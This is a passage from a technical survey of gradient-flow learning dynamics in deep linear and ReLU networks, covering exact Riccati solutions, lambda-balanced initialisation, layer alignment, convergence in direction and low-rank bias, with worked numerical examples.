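In the theorem, the starting scale goes to zero while the width stays fixed. To compare starting scales, Jacot and colleagues give each weight a variance of w^(−γ), where w is the width of the hidden layers. As w grows, a network with γ below 1 starts ever closer to a global minimum and far from every saddle. Training is then lazy, the loss falls exponentially, and the plateaus disappear. With γ above 1, the network starts close to the saddle at the origin, and wider networks have longer plateaus. The standard variance of 1/w corresponds to γ = 1, the boundary between these two regimes. In simulations of four-layer networks with widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, plateaus still appeared at γ = 1, but they were about equally long at widths 100 and 1,000.

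Networks in the two regimes learn different functions when the data do not determine P. In another experiment, networks were trained to recover a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. For γ below 1, the learned matrices had nearly full rank and predicted the hidden entries no better than a matrix of zeros. For γ above 1, the test error approached zero, but training time grows without limit as the starting weights shrink.

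In the six-layer networks of Corlouer and colleagues, the sharp drops in the loss coincided with increases in the numerical rank of P, with or without minibatch noise.

#### Predictions for linear networks

Zhang and colleagues explain the stages by combining the early growth with a property of gradient flow. If the incoming and outgoing weights of some hidden units are fixed combinations of those of other units, gradient flow preserves this relation throughout training. A two-layer linear network whose weights use only r hidden directions therefore behaves exactly like a network of width r. Early growth brings the weights close to such a state with r = 1, and the network then moves toward the best solution that a single unit can express, which is usually a saddle of the full network. Near that saddle, the remaining modes again follow linearized equations, with the learned mode removed from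 C_yx. This account of the later stages is heuristic, but simulations support it.

Simulations of two-layer networks learning three modes matched two predictions of this account. The first is that width should matter little once there are enough units for every mode, because the stages come from differences between the modes' strengths, not from differences between units. The loss curves for different widths were nearly the same. The second is that when the three strengths are equal, the loss should have only the first plateau, because the network learns all the modes together. The simulations showed this too.

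The third prediction is that a network should also learn in stages if it starts with large weights of low rank plus a small random perturbation. In simulations, the loss first fell exponentially, with no initial plateau, and then showed plateaus separated by sigmoid drops. If the starting rank equalled the rank of the target, the loss fell exponentially to the end, but the learned weights still had low rank, so an exponential loss curve doesn't prove that training was lazy.

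With large random weights of full rank, the stages become less distinct. At intermediate scales, the plateaus are shorter and the path stays farther from the saddles, but the network still learns the modes roughly in order. Networks with a single output have no intermediate saddles, because one hidden unit can express every linear function. This is why Watanabe's two-phase curves show only the initial plateau. For deeper linear networks, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each stage also adds one rank to the weights, and their simulations support this.

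## 1998 to 2026: exact solutions from unaligned starting weights

The linearized equations hold only while the weights are tiny, and the 2013 sigmoid solution requires starting weights that are already aligned with the data. *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* (Fukumizu, 1998) gives a formula without either restriction that covers all of training for two layers with whitened inputs and the squared loss. The formula still restricts how the two layers relate to each other.

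### One equation for both layers

With whitened inputs, gradient flow follows

τ dW_1^T/dt = C_yx^T W_2 − W_1^T (W_2^T W_2)

τ dW_2/dt = C_yx W_1^T − W_2 (W_1 W_1^T).

Now stack the layers into one tall matrix Q, with W_1^T on top and W_2 below, and put the data into a symmetric matrix F:

Q = [W_1^T; W_2] and F = [0 C_yx^T; C_yx 0].

The first terms of the two equations together are FQ. The brackets are W_2^T W_2 in one equation and W_1 W_1^T in the other. If the weights are balanced, these matrices are equal, and each is half of their sum, which is Q^T Q. Both equations then become

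τ dQ/dt = F Q − ½ Q Q^T Q.

This has the form of Oja's equation, which comes from a 1982 model of a neuron that learns principal components. It is still cubic, but the matrix M = Q Q^T obeys a quadratic one, called a matrix Riccati equation:

τ dM/dt = F M + M F − M².

To solve it, let X(t) = e^(Ft/τ) Q(0), which is how the weights would grow without the cubic term. Let N(t) be the identity plus 1/τ times the integral of X^T X from 0 to t. Then

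M(t) = X N^(−1) X^T.

Differentiating the two outer factors gives F M + M F, and differentiating N^(−1) gives −M². X is the early growth continued forever, and N increasingly limits M as that growth accumulates. With one weight per layer and equal starting weights, the formula reduces to the sigmoid curve.

The four blocks of M are the end-to-end matrix P, its transpose, W_1^T W_1 and W_2 W_2^T. Rotating the hidden layer leaves M unchanged, so the formula determines the weights only up to such a rotation.

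For each mode of the data, F has two eigenvectors. One concatenates the input direction v with the output direction u and has eigenvalue s, and the other concatenates v with −u and has eigenvalue −s. The first corresponds to the growing sum a + b in the linearized equations, and the second to the shrinking difference a − b. If the hidden layer has only p units, the p strongest modes occupy all of them, which leads to the minimum that Baldi and Hornik described.

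#### What the solution assumes

Fukumizu assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, as many outputs as inputs, and a hidden layer no wider than either. The two starting weight matrices must be balanced and have the highest rank that this width allows.

Balanced layers already share their singular vectors, so the solution describes how aligned layers turn together toward the data. It can't show how unaligned layers become aligned with each other.

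*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that a random Gaussian start does not satisfy the balance condition. With a nonzero imbalance matrix Δ_1, the equation for Q gains the terms ½ W_1^T Δ_1 in its upper half and −½ W_2 Δ_1 in its lower half. Because Δ_1 acts on the hidden side of the weights and M contains no information about that side, the equation for M no longer depends on M alone, unless Δ_1 is proportional to the identity and so acts the same way in every hidden direction.

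Fukumizu derived the formula to explain overtraining, in which the error on new data reaches its minimum partway through training and then rises. In simulations averaged over 100 training sets, linear networks overtrained clearly when they had more hidden units than the true function needed, but not when they had the right number. The surplus units can only fit modes that come from noise. These modes are weak, so the network learns them late, and stopping early keeps their contribution small.

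### How the weights turn toward the data

Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, extended the solution to unequal numbers of inputs and outputs and to wide hidden layers. They also rewrote it using only decaying exponentials, because the original form is often numerically unstable. They then used it to follow how the network's singular vectors align with those of the data, a process that earlier work had assumed was already complete.

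In this example, the data has two modes with strengths s_1 = 2 and s_2 = 1, and P is written in the singular directions of the data. The diagonal entries a_1 and a_2 are the learned strengths, and the off-diagonal entry b is an unwanted connection from one mode's input to the other's output. The table shows a balanced network that starts with a_1 = a_2 = 0.001 and b = 0.0005, with τ = 1. Its top singular vector starts 45 degrees from the stronger mode.

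| Time | a_1 (target 2) | a_2 (target 1) | b (target 0) | Angle to the stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 45° |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 11.5° |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.044 | 0.077 | 3.9° |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.23 | 0.038 | 1.2° |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.006 | 0.2° |

The angle shrinks steadily, but the unwanted connection first grows to 160 times its starting value. Its equation shows why:

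τ db/dt = b (s_1 + s_2 − 2a_1 − 2a_2).

The quantity b grows until the network has learned half of the two modes' combined strength, and then decays. Braun and colleagues describe this as an initial misalignment that becomes visible only after training amplifies it. In their two-mode examples, the peak is most noticeable when the starting weights are of intermediate size. Large starting weights give no peak, because b decays from the first step.

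Braun and colleagues conclude that the unwanted connections stay near zero if the starting weights are small, which justifies the older assumption of a decoupled start. This holds only if the two modes have different strengths. In the example, making the starting weights a thousand times smaller lowers the peak of these connections from 0.08 to 0.015. If both modes had the same strength s, the peak would be 13% of s however small the starting weights were.

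#### Large balanced weights

Rich training usually has slow, step-like learning curves, and lazy training has fast exponential ones. Braun and colleagues found that large balanced weights learn along fast exponential curves but still end with a hidden layer that reflects the task. This structure arises because balanced weights that reach the best linear map must satisfy W_1^T W_1 = V S V^T and W_2 W_2^T = U S U^T, whatever their starting size.

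They illustrated this with eight living things arranged in a tree. Three networks learned the same function from different starting weights. The networks that started with small random weights and large balanced weights ended with the same pattern of similarities between items, but the one that started with large unbalanced random weights did not. The same result implies that once a balanced network has fully learned a new task, the product of its layers retains nothing of the old one.

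If a network has learned a task and all the targets then change sign, gradient flow takes the weights to the saddle at zero, and the network never learns the new targets. With one weight per layer, these starting weights lie on the line a = −b. In simulations, rounding errors push the weights off this path, but learning is extremely slow near the saddle.

### When one layer is larger than the other

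Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the case in which the imbalance is a multiple of the identity:

W_2^T W_2 − W_1 W_1^T = λI.

They call such weights λ-balanced. When λ is positive, the second layer has the larger weights. The derivation is the same as before, except that F now has −λ/2 on the upper half of its diagonal and +λ/2 on the lower half. According to Dominé and colleagues, Tarmoun and colleagues had relaxed exact balance in 2021, but that earlier solution was unstable and harder to interpret.

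The condition limits the width of the hidden layer. A positive λ requires at least as many outputs as hidden units, and a negative λ at least as many inputs, because the matrix of the layer with larger weights must have rank equal to the number of hidden units. Dominé and colleagues prove their main theorem for a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output. They also prove that standard random starting weights approach λ-balance in an infinite-width limit. This limit can apply only if the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output.

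#### From sigmoid to exponential curves

With a decoupled start, each mode still reduces to two numbers a and b, now with b² − a² = λ. Their product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u).

When λ = 0, this is the sigmoid equation. When |λ| is much larger than the mode strengths, the square root stays close to |λ|, and every mode approaches its target exponentially at that same rate. The table shows when each mode is half learned, starting from u = 0.001 with τ = 1.

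| λ | Mode with s = 2 | Mode with s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 6.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

As λ grows, the network loses its preference for strong modes and shifts from rich to lazy training, even if its initial output is close to zero. The regime therefore depends on the relative size of the weights in the two layers as well as their overall scale.

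At the end of training, each mode's squared singular value is √(s² + λ²/4) + λ/2 in the second layer and √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 in the first. In the lazy case λ = 10, the two modes in the table have squared singular values of 10.39 and 10.02 in the second layer, so that layer scales every hidden direction about equally. The first layer, whose values are only 0.385 and 0.025, has learned the task.

The layers still share their singular vectors exactly, as in any network whose imbalance is a multiple of the identity. But that alignment is not very informative, since almost any direction would serve as the large layer's top singular vector. The tangent kernel depends mostly on the large layer, so it hardly changes during training. Dominé and colleagues call this the semi-structured lazy regime. When both layers start with large Gaussian weights, neither acquires the structure of the task.

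The imbalance also increases the norm of the final weights. A mode of strength s ends with a total squared weight of √(4s² + λ²). For s = 2, this is 4 when λ = 0 and 10.8 when λ = 10. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the balanced solution is therefore the least sensitive to random noise in the weights.

An imbalance can also help when the targets change sign. Because a² − b² stays nonzero, the weights never reach the saddle at the origin, and the network learns the reversed task. Dominé and colleagues also trained networks on the tree of living things, then taught them a new property for only one item. Networks with λ = 0 or a large positive λ extended the property to related items, but networks with a large negative λ did not, because their large first layer had learned nothing about how the items were related.

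#### Delayed rich training

Whether a large layer can stay nearly fixed depends on the network's shape. In a network with more inputs than outputs and as many hidden units as outputs, training stays lazy if the second layer is the large one, because small changes to the first layer can produce any linear map. If the first layer is the large one, its rows span only some of the input directions. The second layer can only combine those directions, so the first layer eventually has to turn. Dominé and colleagues find that such networks start out lazy and enter a rich phase after a delay that grows with |λ|. The roles of the two layers reverse when the network has more outputs than inputs.

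### Layers that never align

Every exact solution described so far starts with layers that share singular vectors. *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2025) solves a case with arbitrary starting weights. The network has one output and any number of hidden units, but all the inputs must lie on a single line.

The first layer then affects the output only through a, the hidden vector it produces for an input of unit size. The second layer is a vector b, and the output is γ a · b, where γ is a fixed scaling factor. If both layers have the same step size, training multiplies a + b by a factor that changes over time and divides a − b by the same factor, as in the earlier example with one input. Xu and Ziyin give this factor as an explicit function of time.

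In this solution, the area of the parallelogram that a and b span stays constant, and the tangent of the angle between them equals this area divided by a · b. The angle therefore shrinks if training increases a · b from a positive value, and grows if training reduces it.

In an earlier example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) started 45 degrees apart, with a product of 1 and an area of 1. Training toward a target of 4 reduced the angle to 14 degrees. With a target of 0.5, the angle grows to 63 degrees. Xu and Ziyin call this learning by disalignment, which happens when the network starts with aligned layers and an output that is too large. They prove that the cosine of the angle never reverses direction during training.

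The same calculation shows when wide networks fail to align. Suppose the target is 1 and the network has 10,000 hidden units with Gaussian weights of variance 1. Then a and b start almost perpendicular, and the area is about 10,000.

| Scaling factor γ | Final a · b | Final angle | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√d = 0.01 | 100 | 89.4° | Lazy |
| 1/d = 0.0001 | 10,000 | 45° | Rich |

With the larger factor, a tiny change in the weights fits the target, so the layers remain almost perpendicular. With the smaller factor, a · b must become as large as the area, and the layers partly align. Neither network aligns fully, because gradient flow preserves the area. Xu and Ziyin point out that stochastic gradient descent does converge to perfectly aligned solutions on this problem.

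In experiments on networks of this width with γ = 1/√d and γ = 1/d, the linear networks followed the predicted curves, and networks with ReLU, sigmoid and two other activation functions showed the same pattern of rising or falling alignment. In a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, alignment between neighbouring layers also rose during training, but not when the starting weights were large.

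Xu and Ziyin suggest that disalignment may explain why large starting weights often hurt performance. Their evidence comes from training ResNet-18, a convolutional image network, on CIFAR-10. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy, but those with larger starting weights had lower test accuracy and a larger final weight norm. That fits misaligned layers, but large starting weights can leave a large norm for other reasons.

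Other work in 2025 widened the set of solvable two-layer networks. *Exact Learning Dynamics of Bottlenecked and Wide Deep Linear Networks* covers hidden layers narrower or wider than the input and output, including the narrow layers used in low-rank adaptation, a method for fine-tuning large models. In *Exact and Rich Feature Learning Dynamics of Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a regression problem by tracking the weights of the second layer and the projection of the first layer onto the feature vector in the data.

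### Directions first, strengths later, in large networks

In October 2026, Martin and colleagues used the Riccati solution to study networks that must learn hundreds of modes at once. The inputs are whitened, and the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in fixed proportion, with fewer hidden units than inputs. The second layer starts at zero. The first layer starts as √(2ρ) times a random matrix with perpendicular unit rows, so the starting weights have no relation to the data. The imbalance matrix is 2ρ times the identity, so the formula for λ-balanced weights applies.

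The layers share their singular vectors throughout, as in every λ-balanced network. The alignment that Martin and colleagues describe is therefore data alignment, between the singular vectors of P and those of C_yx.

#### The alignment phase

While the linearized equations hold, a mode of strength x grows by a factor of about e^(2xt). The scale ρ multiplies all modes equally, so it does not affect the directions of the singular vectors. These vectors turn toward the singular vectors of the data at times of order 1, while P and the loss barely change.

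The speed depends on the gaps between the strengths. For a network of fixed size, the squared error in the space of the top k singular vectors shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_(k+1))t). As the network grows, the gaps between neighbouring strengths shrink to zero. Martin and colleagues prove that the average error per dimension still shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, and exponentially if the distribution of strengths has a gap between the top k and the rest.

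The width affects convergence in a similar way. If there are more hidden units than nonzero modes, the space the network uses converges exponentially to the correct one. If there are fewer, the network has to separate modes of nearly equal strength at the cutoff, and the squared error shrinks only like 1/t.

#### The learning phase

A mode becomes visible when ρ e^(2xt) reaches ordinary size. At time t = T ln(1/ρ), this quantity equals ρ^(1 − 2xT). As ρ goes to zero, it vanishes for x below 1/(2T) and grows without limit for x above 1/(2T). By that time, the network has therefore learned every mode stronger than

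1/(2T)

and none of the weaker ones, as long as it has enough hidden units. For ρ = 10^(−8), ln(1/ρ) is 18.4, so the network learns modes of strength 2, 1 and 0.5 at times of about 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4.

In a small network, this produces plateaus and drops in the loss. In the limit of large networks, these steps merge into a threshold that moves smoothly down the spectrum. The remaining loss comes only from modes below the threshold, not from misaligned directions.

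Martin and colleagues checked these results with gradient descent at a step size of 0.001, averaged over 10 runs. One set of networks had 500 inputs, 375 hidden units, 500 outputs and a target of rank 275. As ρ decreased, the alignment error followed nearly the same curve, but the loss began to fall later. Plotted against t/ln(1/ρ), the loss curves approached the predicted limit. In simulations with 24 inputs, the separate steps were visible. To compare the singular values with the limit, they set ρ to 10^(−40), because the time between the two phases grows only logarithmically as ρ shrinks.

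The result describes how the network fits C_yx and does not cover predictions on new data. Martin and colleagues note that stopping early would help only if the real signal is stronger than the noise, which agrees with Fukumizu's account of overtraining. Martin and colleagues also expect the early alignment with C_yx to occur without whitening, because the input correlations enter only through terms that are negligible at that stage. The later phase would change, since the learning order could then depend on the training path. According to Watanabe and colleagues, exact solutions for the weights are generally unavailable when the inputs are not whitened.

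### Why three layers are harder

No comparable formula is known for three or more layers. The two-layer solution begins with the term FQ, which is linear in the weights because each layer's gradient contains the data multiplied by one other layer. With three layers, the corresponding term for W_1 is W_2^T W_3^T C_yx, which multiplies two unknown matrices. Even tiny weights then follow nonlinear equations, which a matrix exponential cannot solve.

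A network with one output shows the difference. Suppose that its layers are balanced, its inputs are whitened and the correct function is s β · x. Let r be the length of P and θ its angle to β. With τ = 1, the equation of Arora and colleagues gives

dθ/dt = −s r^(1 − 2/L) sin θ.

As in Lin and Zhang's classification problem, the length of P affects how fast it turns unless L = 2, which is why alignment and growth separate cleanly with two layers. With three layers and r = 0.001, P turns ten times more slowly than in a two-layer network, and it turns faster as it grows, so its direction and length have to be solved together.

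With several outputs, the singular vectors cause difficulty too. Wendin and Altafini point out that the singular value decomposition does not carry over well to products of matrices. Balanced and decoupled weights are exceptions. But for balanced networks with more than two layers, the equation for P contains fractional powers of P P^T and has no known solution when the singular vectors can turn.

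Xu and Ziyin conjecture that a model much more general than theirs would have too few conservation laws, compared with its number of weights, to be solvable. However, the Riccati solution shows that some networks with many outputs are solvable even though their conserved quantities do not determine the weights.

Several partial results exist for deeper networks:

- *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reduces balanced networks of any depth to an equation for one number per mode and gives an exact implicit solution.
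- *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) treats networks with one output and any starting weights. It proves that gradient flow has a unique solution for all time. But the equation for P contains the products of all the layers above and below each layer, so it does not depend on P alone.
- Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, study deep networks that start from random weights. As Martin and colleagues describe the method, it reduces training to a few correlation and response functions when the width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow together.

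Bordelon and Pehlevan's method comes closest to a general theory, and Martin and colleagues propose extending it to small starting weights. They also list as an open problem a rigorous account of the order in which alignment and growth occur in deeper networks.

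## 2018 to 2026: theorems for nonlinear networks

The layers of a deep linear network align because neighbouring weight matrices multiply directly. Ordinary networks put an activation function between them, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With a ReLU, most of the conservation law that ties neighbouring singular vectors together no longer holds, and a network can fit its data perfectly while its layers stay completely unaligned. Several theorems carry over to nonlinear networks in weaker forms. The full conservation law still holds wherever two matrices multiply directly, as they do inside the attention layers of language models.

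### What a ReLU leaves of the conservation law

Let w_i be row i of W_1, the incoming weights of hidden neuron i, and let a_i be column i of W_2, its outgoing weights. For one training example, let h be the vector that enters W_1, z_i = w_i · h the number that neuron i receives, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves W_2. The neuron outputs σ(z_i), where σ is the ReLU. The chain rule gives

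∂loss/∂w_i = σ'(z_i) (a_i · g) h

∂loss/∂a_i = σ(z_i) g.

The slope σ'(z_i) is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so σ(z_i) = σ'(z_i) z_i. Entry (i, j) of the imbalance matrix is w_i · w_j − a_i · a_j. Under gradient flow it changes at the rate

(σ'(z_j) − σ'(z_i)) [(a_i · g) z_j − (a_j · g) z_i],

summed over the training examples.

In a linear network every slope is 1, so no entry ever changes. With ReLUs, the rate of change is guaranteed to be zero only on the diagonal, where i = j. So for every neuron, the squared norm of the incoming weights minus the squared norm of the outgoing weights stays constant, which is Theorem 2.1 of Du and colleagues. The theorem holds at any depth, for any differentiable loss, and for every activation with σ(z) = σ'(z) z, including the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

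An off-diagonal entry can change whenever an example activates one of the two neurons but not the other. Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon*, proved that the entry stays constant if both neurons are active on exactly the same examples, and that the full matrix is not conserved in general. Their result also covers convolutional and residual networks, but it assumes no weight changes sign during the period considered.

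No other conserved quantity replaces the lost entries. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* proved that everything a two-layer ReLU network conserves is a function of the diagonal differences, as long as no two neurons switch on at the same boundary. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extended this result to convolutional layers, which conserve one number per hidden channel. With 100 hidden neurons and enough inputs and outputs, a linear network conserves 5,050 independent numbers and a ReLU network conserves 100.

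The diagonal is enough to make ReLU layers grow together, but Ji and Telgarsky's 2018 proof needs the whole matrix. It uses the matrix to pass the last layer's rank-one structure down to the layers below, and this step fails with ReLUs.

### A network that fits its data with unaligned layers

Three points in the plane are enough to show the failure. Let (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the label +1 and let (0, 1) have the label −1. The ReLU network with weights

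W_1 = [1 0; −1 0; 0 1] and W_2 = (1, 1, −1)

computes |x_1| − max(0, x_2), which equals the correct label on all three points. Every neuron has an incoming norm of 1 and an outgoing weight of size 1, so the diagonal of the imbalance matrix is zero. The singular values of W_1 are 1.41 and 1, and its top left singular vector is u_1 = (1, −1, 0)/√2. W_2 has a single row, so v_2 = (1, 1, −1)/√3. The overlap is (1 − 1 + 0)/√6 = 0, which means that the layers are as far from aligned as two layers can be.

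Gradient flow preserves this arrangement. Multiply both layers by a number r and train with the squared loss. Each neuron is active on one point only, and its incoming weights already lie along that point, so training changes its length but not its direction. All three neurons follow the same equation,

dr/dt = r (1 − r²),

and the strength r² traces the sigmoid curve of Saxe and colleagues for a mode of strength 1. With the logistic loss, averaged over the three points, the equation is dr/dt = r/(3 (1 + e^(r²))). The weights then grow forever and the loss goes to zero. The overlap stays at exactly zero in both cases. The imbalance between the first two neurons is −2r², so it grows along with the weights. In a linear network it would stay fixed and become negligible.

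Some neurons in this example receive an input of exactly zero, so the calculation depends on the common convention that the ReLU has slope 0 there. The data also violate the separability assumption of the linear theorem, because no linear function is positive on both (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Moving the positive points to (0.96, −0.28) and (−0.96, −0.28) fixes both problems. The function −x_2 now separates the classes. If the rows of W_1 are the three points in the modified data, each neuron is still active only on its own point, and none receives an input of zero. The squared singular values of W_1 are 1.84 and 1.16, u_1 is the same as before, and the overlap is still zero.

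In the tilted version, a whole region of starting weights leads to unaligned layers. If a row of W_1 starts slightly off its point, training adds only multiples of that point to the row. This initial error stays fixed while the row grows without limit under the logistic loss, so the row's direction converges to the point. Ji and Telgarsky's 2018 theorem guarantees that a linear network trained on the same three points would align from any start that meets the theorem's conditions.

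At r = 1 the squared weights of the unaligned layers sum to 6, the smallest sum with which a two-layer ReLU network of any width can reach a margin of 1 on all three points. For any unit vector u, the sum Σ y_i σ(u · x_i) lies between −1 and 1, so a neuron with input weights w and output weight a adds at most |a| ‖w‖ ≤ ½ (a² + ‖w‖²) to the total Σ y_i f(x_i). A margin of 1 on all three points requires that total to be at least 3, so the squared weights must sum to at least 6.

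Misalignment does no harm here because W_2 acts on the output of the ReLU, not on the output of W_1 itself. For the input (1, 0), W_1 produces (1, −1, 0), and the ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0). The direction u_1 has a negative entry, so no hidden vector can lie along it after the ReLU.

### Late training: convergence in direction

Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the weights of some nonlinear classifiers converge in direction during training (Theorem 3.1). Under gradient flow with the logistic or exponential loss, the vector of all the weights, divided by its norm, travels a path of finite length and therefore converges. The network must be homogeneous, which permits ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers but rules out biases and skip connections. The sum of the losses must also start below ℓ(0), as in the linear case.

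A further condition, called definability, excludes functions that oscillate forever. It sounds like a technicality, but Lyu and Li had found a smooth homogeneous function, shaped like a Mexican hat, on which gradient flow spirals and never settles on a direction. The proof relies on a smoothed version of the margin,

ℓ^(−1)(total loss) / ‖W‖^L,

where W stands for all the weights. Lyu and Li had proved that this quantity never decreases and has a finite limit. Ji and Telgarsky show that late in training, definability makes the remaining path length at most a function of the remaining gap to that limit. Each example's output divided by ‖W‖^L therefore converges too, and the decision boundary stops moving.

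Theorem 4.1, on weight–gradient alignment, additionally requires the gradient of each output to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that small changes in the weights cause proportionally small changes in the gradient. Plain ReLU networks don't meet this condition, because the gradient of the output with respect to w_i includes an example's input while the neuron is active on that example and abruptly drops it when w_i · h crosses zero. The squared ReLU, max(0, z)², meets the condition.

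For plain ReLU networks, Lyu and Li's earlier work supplies a weaker statement. The limit direction is a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem, which asks for the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. At a stationary point where the gradients exist, each layer has the form

W_k = Σ_i λ_i y_i b_i h_i^T,

where h_i is the vector that enters layer k for example i, b_i is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the vector that leaves the layer, and the λ_i are non-negative numbers that vanish except on the examples closest to the boundary. In a linear network with one output, b_i is the same for every example, so the sum collapses to rank one and neighbouring layers align. With ReLUs, b_i depends on which neurons example i activates, and the rank can be higher.

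The tilted example satisfies the formula with every λ_i equal to 1. The weights lie exactly along the sum of the signed gradients, but the layers' top singular vectors are orthogonal. So weight–gradient alignment implies layer alignment only in linear networks.

A stationary point of the margin problem need not be optimal, but *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* proves that for a two-layer ReLU network it is at least a local optimum if no neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any example. The proof describes each neuron by a single vector, which makes the problem convex as long as the same neurons stay active. Ji and Telgarsky proved a nearly global guarantee for a network with one trained layer of squared ReLUs. If, at some time, the neurons' directions cover the sphere to within ε and are already within ε of their limits, the final margin is within 4ε of the best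 that an infinitely wide network could reach. The number of neurons needed to cover the sphere this finely grows exponentially with the input dimension.

### Early training: small starting weights

Linear networks that start with small weights align before the loss falls. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, proved a related result for nonlinear ones. Suppose that the weights start at δ times a fixed vector and that the output is homogeneous of degree L, with L above 2. The outputs then have size δ^L, too small to affect the error. For the squared loss, dividing the weights by δ and slowing the clock by δ^(L−2) gives

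ds/dt = J(s)^T (y − δ^L f(s)),

where s is the rescaled weight vector, f(s) lists the outputs on the training examples and J is the matrix of their derivatives. As δ shrinks, the last term disappears, and what remains is gradient ascent on the correlation Σ y_i f(x_i). Dropping the cubic terms in a two-layer linear network amounts to the same approximation.

Kumar and Haupt's Theorem 1 describes the weights after a time proportional to δ^(−(L−2)), when they are still of order δ. By then the weights either have shrunk nearly to zero or point close to a stationary point of the correlation between the network's output and the labels, restricted to the unit sphere. For a deep linear network with one output, rank-one, aligned layers of equal norm maximise this correlation. The theorem needs locally Lipschitz gradients, so it covers linear and squared-ReLU networks but not plain ReLU ones. Kumar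 and Haupt trace the two-layer ReLU case to work from 2018.

Kumar and Haupt characterise some of the stationary points of ReLU networks of any depth, but do not address whether training reaches them. They consider networks in which every hidden layer has rank one, W_k = p_k q_k^T, where p_k and q_k have equal norm and all of these vectors except q_1 have non-negative entries. Such a network is a stationary point with nonzero correlation exactly when p_k = q_(k+1) for all neighbouring hidden layers, the last layer lies along the final p_k, and q_1 solves a smaller problem with a single input direction. The layers at these points are therefore always aligned. The non-negative entries matter because a ReLU leaves a non-negative vector unchanged, so the signal travels along p_1, p_2 and so on as it would in a linear network.

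Gradient ascent on random data found points of this kind. In all 30 trials with three-layer ReLU networks, the ratio of spectral norm to Frobenius norm in the hidden layers was within 6 × 10⁻⁹ of 1, and the entries were generally non-negative. Kumar and Haupt proved that such points exist for any dataset, but their theorem doesn't explain why gradient ascent converges to them rather than to other points.

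#### Why two-layer ReLU networks can behave differently

With two layers and one output, the correlation splits into a separate term for each neuron. In the original three-point example, a neuron with incoming weights w = (w_1, w_2) and outgoing weight a contributes a (|w_1| − max(0, w_2)). For a fixed length of w, the expression in parentheses is largest in the directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and smallest in the direction (0, 1). From tiny random weights, each neuron therefore turns toward one of these three directions or stops contributing. If each direction attracts at least one neuron, training on the squared loss brings the three groups to equal strength, and the overlap between the layers ends near zero at any width.

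When the output has a higher degree in the weights, a neuron that starts slightly ahead outgrows the others by more. Kumar and Haupt trained 20 hidden squared-ReLU neurons on 100 random points in ten dimensions. By the time the weights had settled on a direction, with the loss almost unchanged, only one neuron had weights visibly different from zero. Zhang and colleagues derive the same effect for two-layer networks with quadratic activations, where the order of learning depends on differences between the neurons' starting weights, rather than on differences between the strengths of the modes as in linear networks.

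Linear networks can stay at low rank because gradient flow preserves any linear dependence between their neurons. For ReLU networks, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers only pairs of neurons in which one is a positive multiple of the other. The neurons of a ReLU network therefore lie on a few rays during a plateau, rather than in a low-dimensional subspace, and each stage of learning adds a kink to the function instead of increasing the rank of the matrix by one.

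Deeper ReLU networks do have a bias toward rank one. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study the directions along which gradient descent leaves the saddle at zero. In the optimal escape direction, the top singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This bound is weak near the input. It guarantees nothing in layer 1, a factor of 2 in layer 16 and a factor of 3 in layer 81. It also applies only to the first escape. Bantzis et al. suggest, but do not prove, that training then visits saddles of increasing rank.

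### Low rank in ReLU networks

In a linear network with one output, the layers align and become rank one together. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, asked whether gradient flow drives ReLU networks toward low rank. They first studied a network with two layers of 2 × 2 weights, trained with the squared loss to map two unit inputs in the plane to two linearly independent unit targets.

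A linear network needs rank two in both layers here, because the target map has rank two. A ReLU network can fit the data with a first layer of rank one. Its two neurons point in opposite directions, each active on one input, and the second layer maps each neuron's output to the right target. Theorem 1 proves that such a solution exists whenever the inputs point in different directions. But Theorem 2 proves that if the angle between the inputs is more than 90 but less than 180 degrees and the weights start small, any zero-loss solution that gradient flow reaches has a first layer of rank two.

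The mechanism is the same as in the three-point example. Once a neuron is active on only one input, it moves only along that input. Each of the two neurons ends up pointing roughly toward its own input, and the inputs are less than 180 degrees apart, so the neurons never become exactly opposite.

Theorem 3 bounds the final weights away from rank one, assuming that the second layer starts at zero and the first in random directions at small scale. For inputs 120 degrees apart, the two rows end between 60 and 150 degrees apart, with lengths above 0.87, with probability at least 22%. The true probability may be much higher. In an experiment with inputs about 91 degrees apart, 79 of 288 runs fitted the data, and all 79 ended with a first layer clearly of rank two.

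#### Depth and small norms

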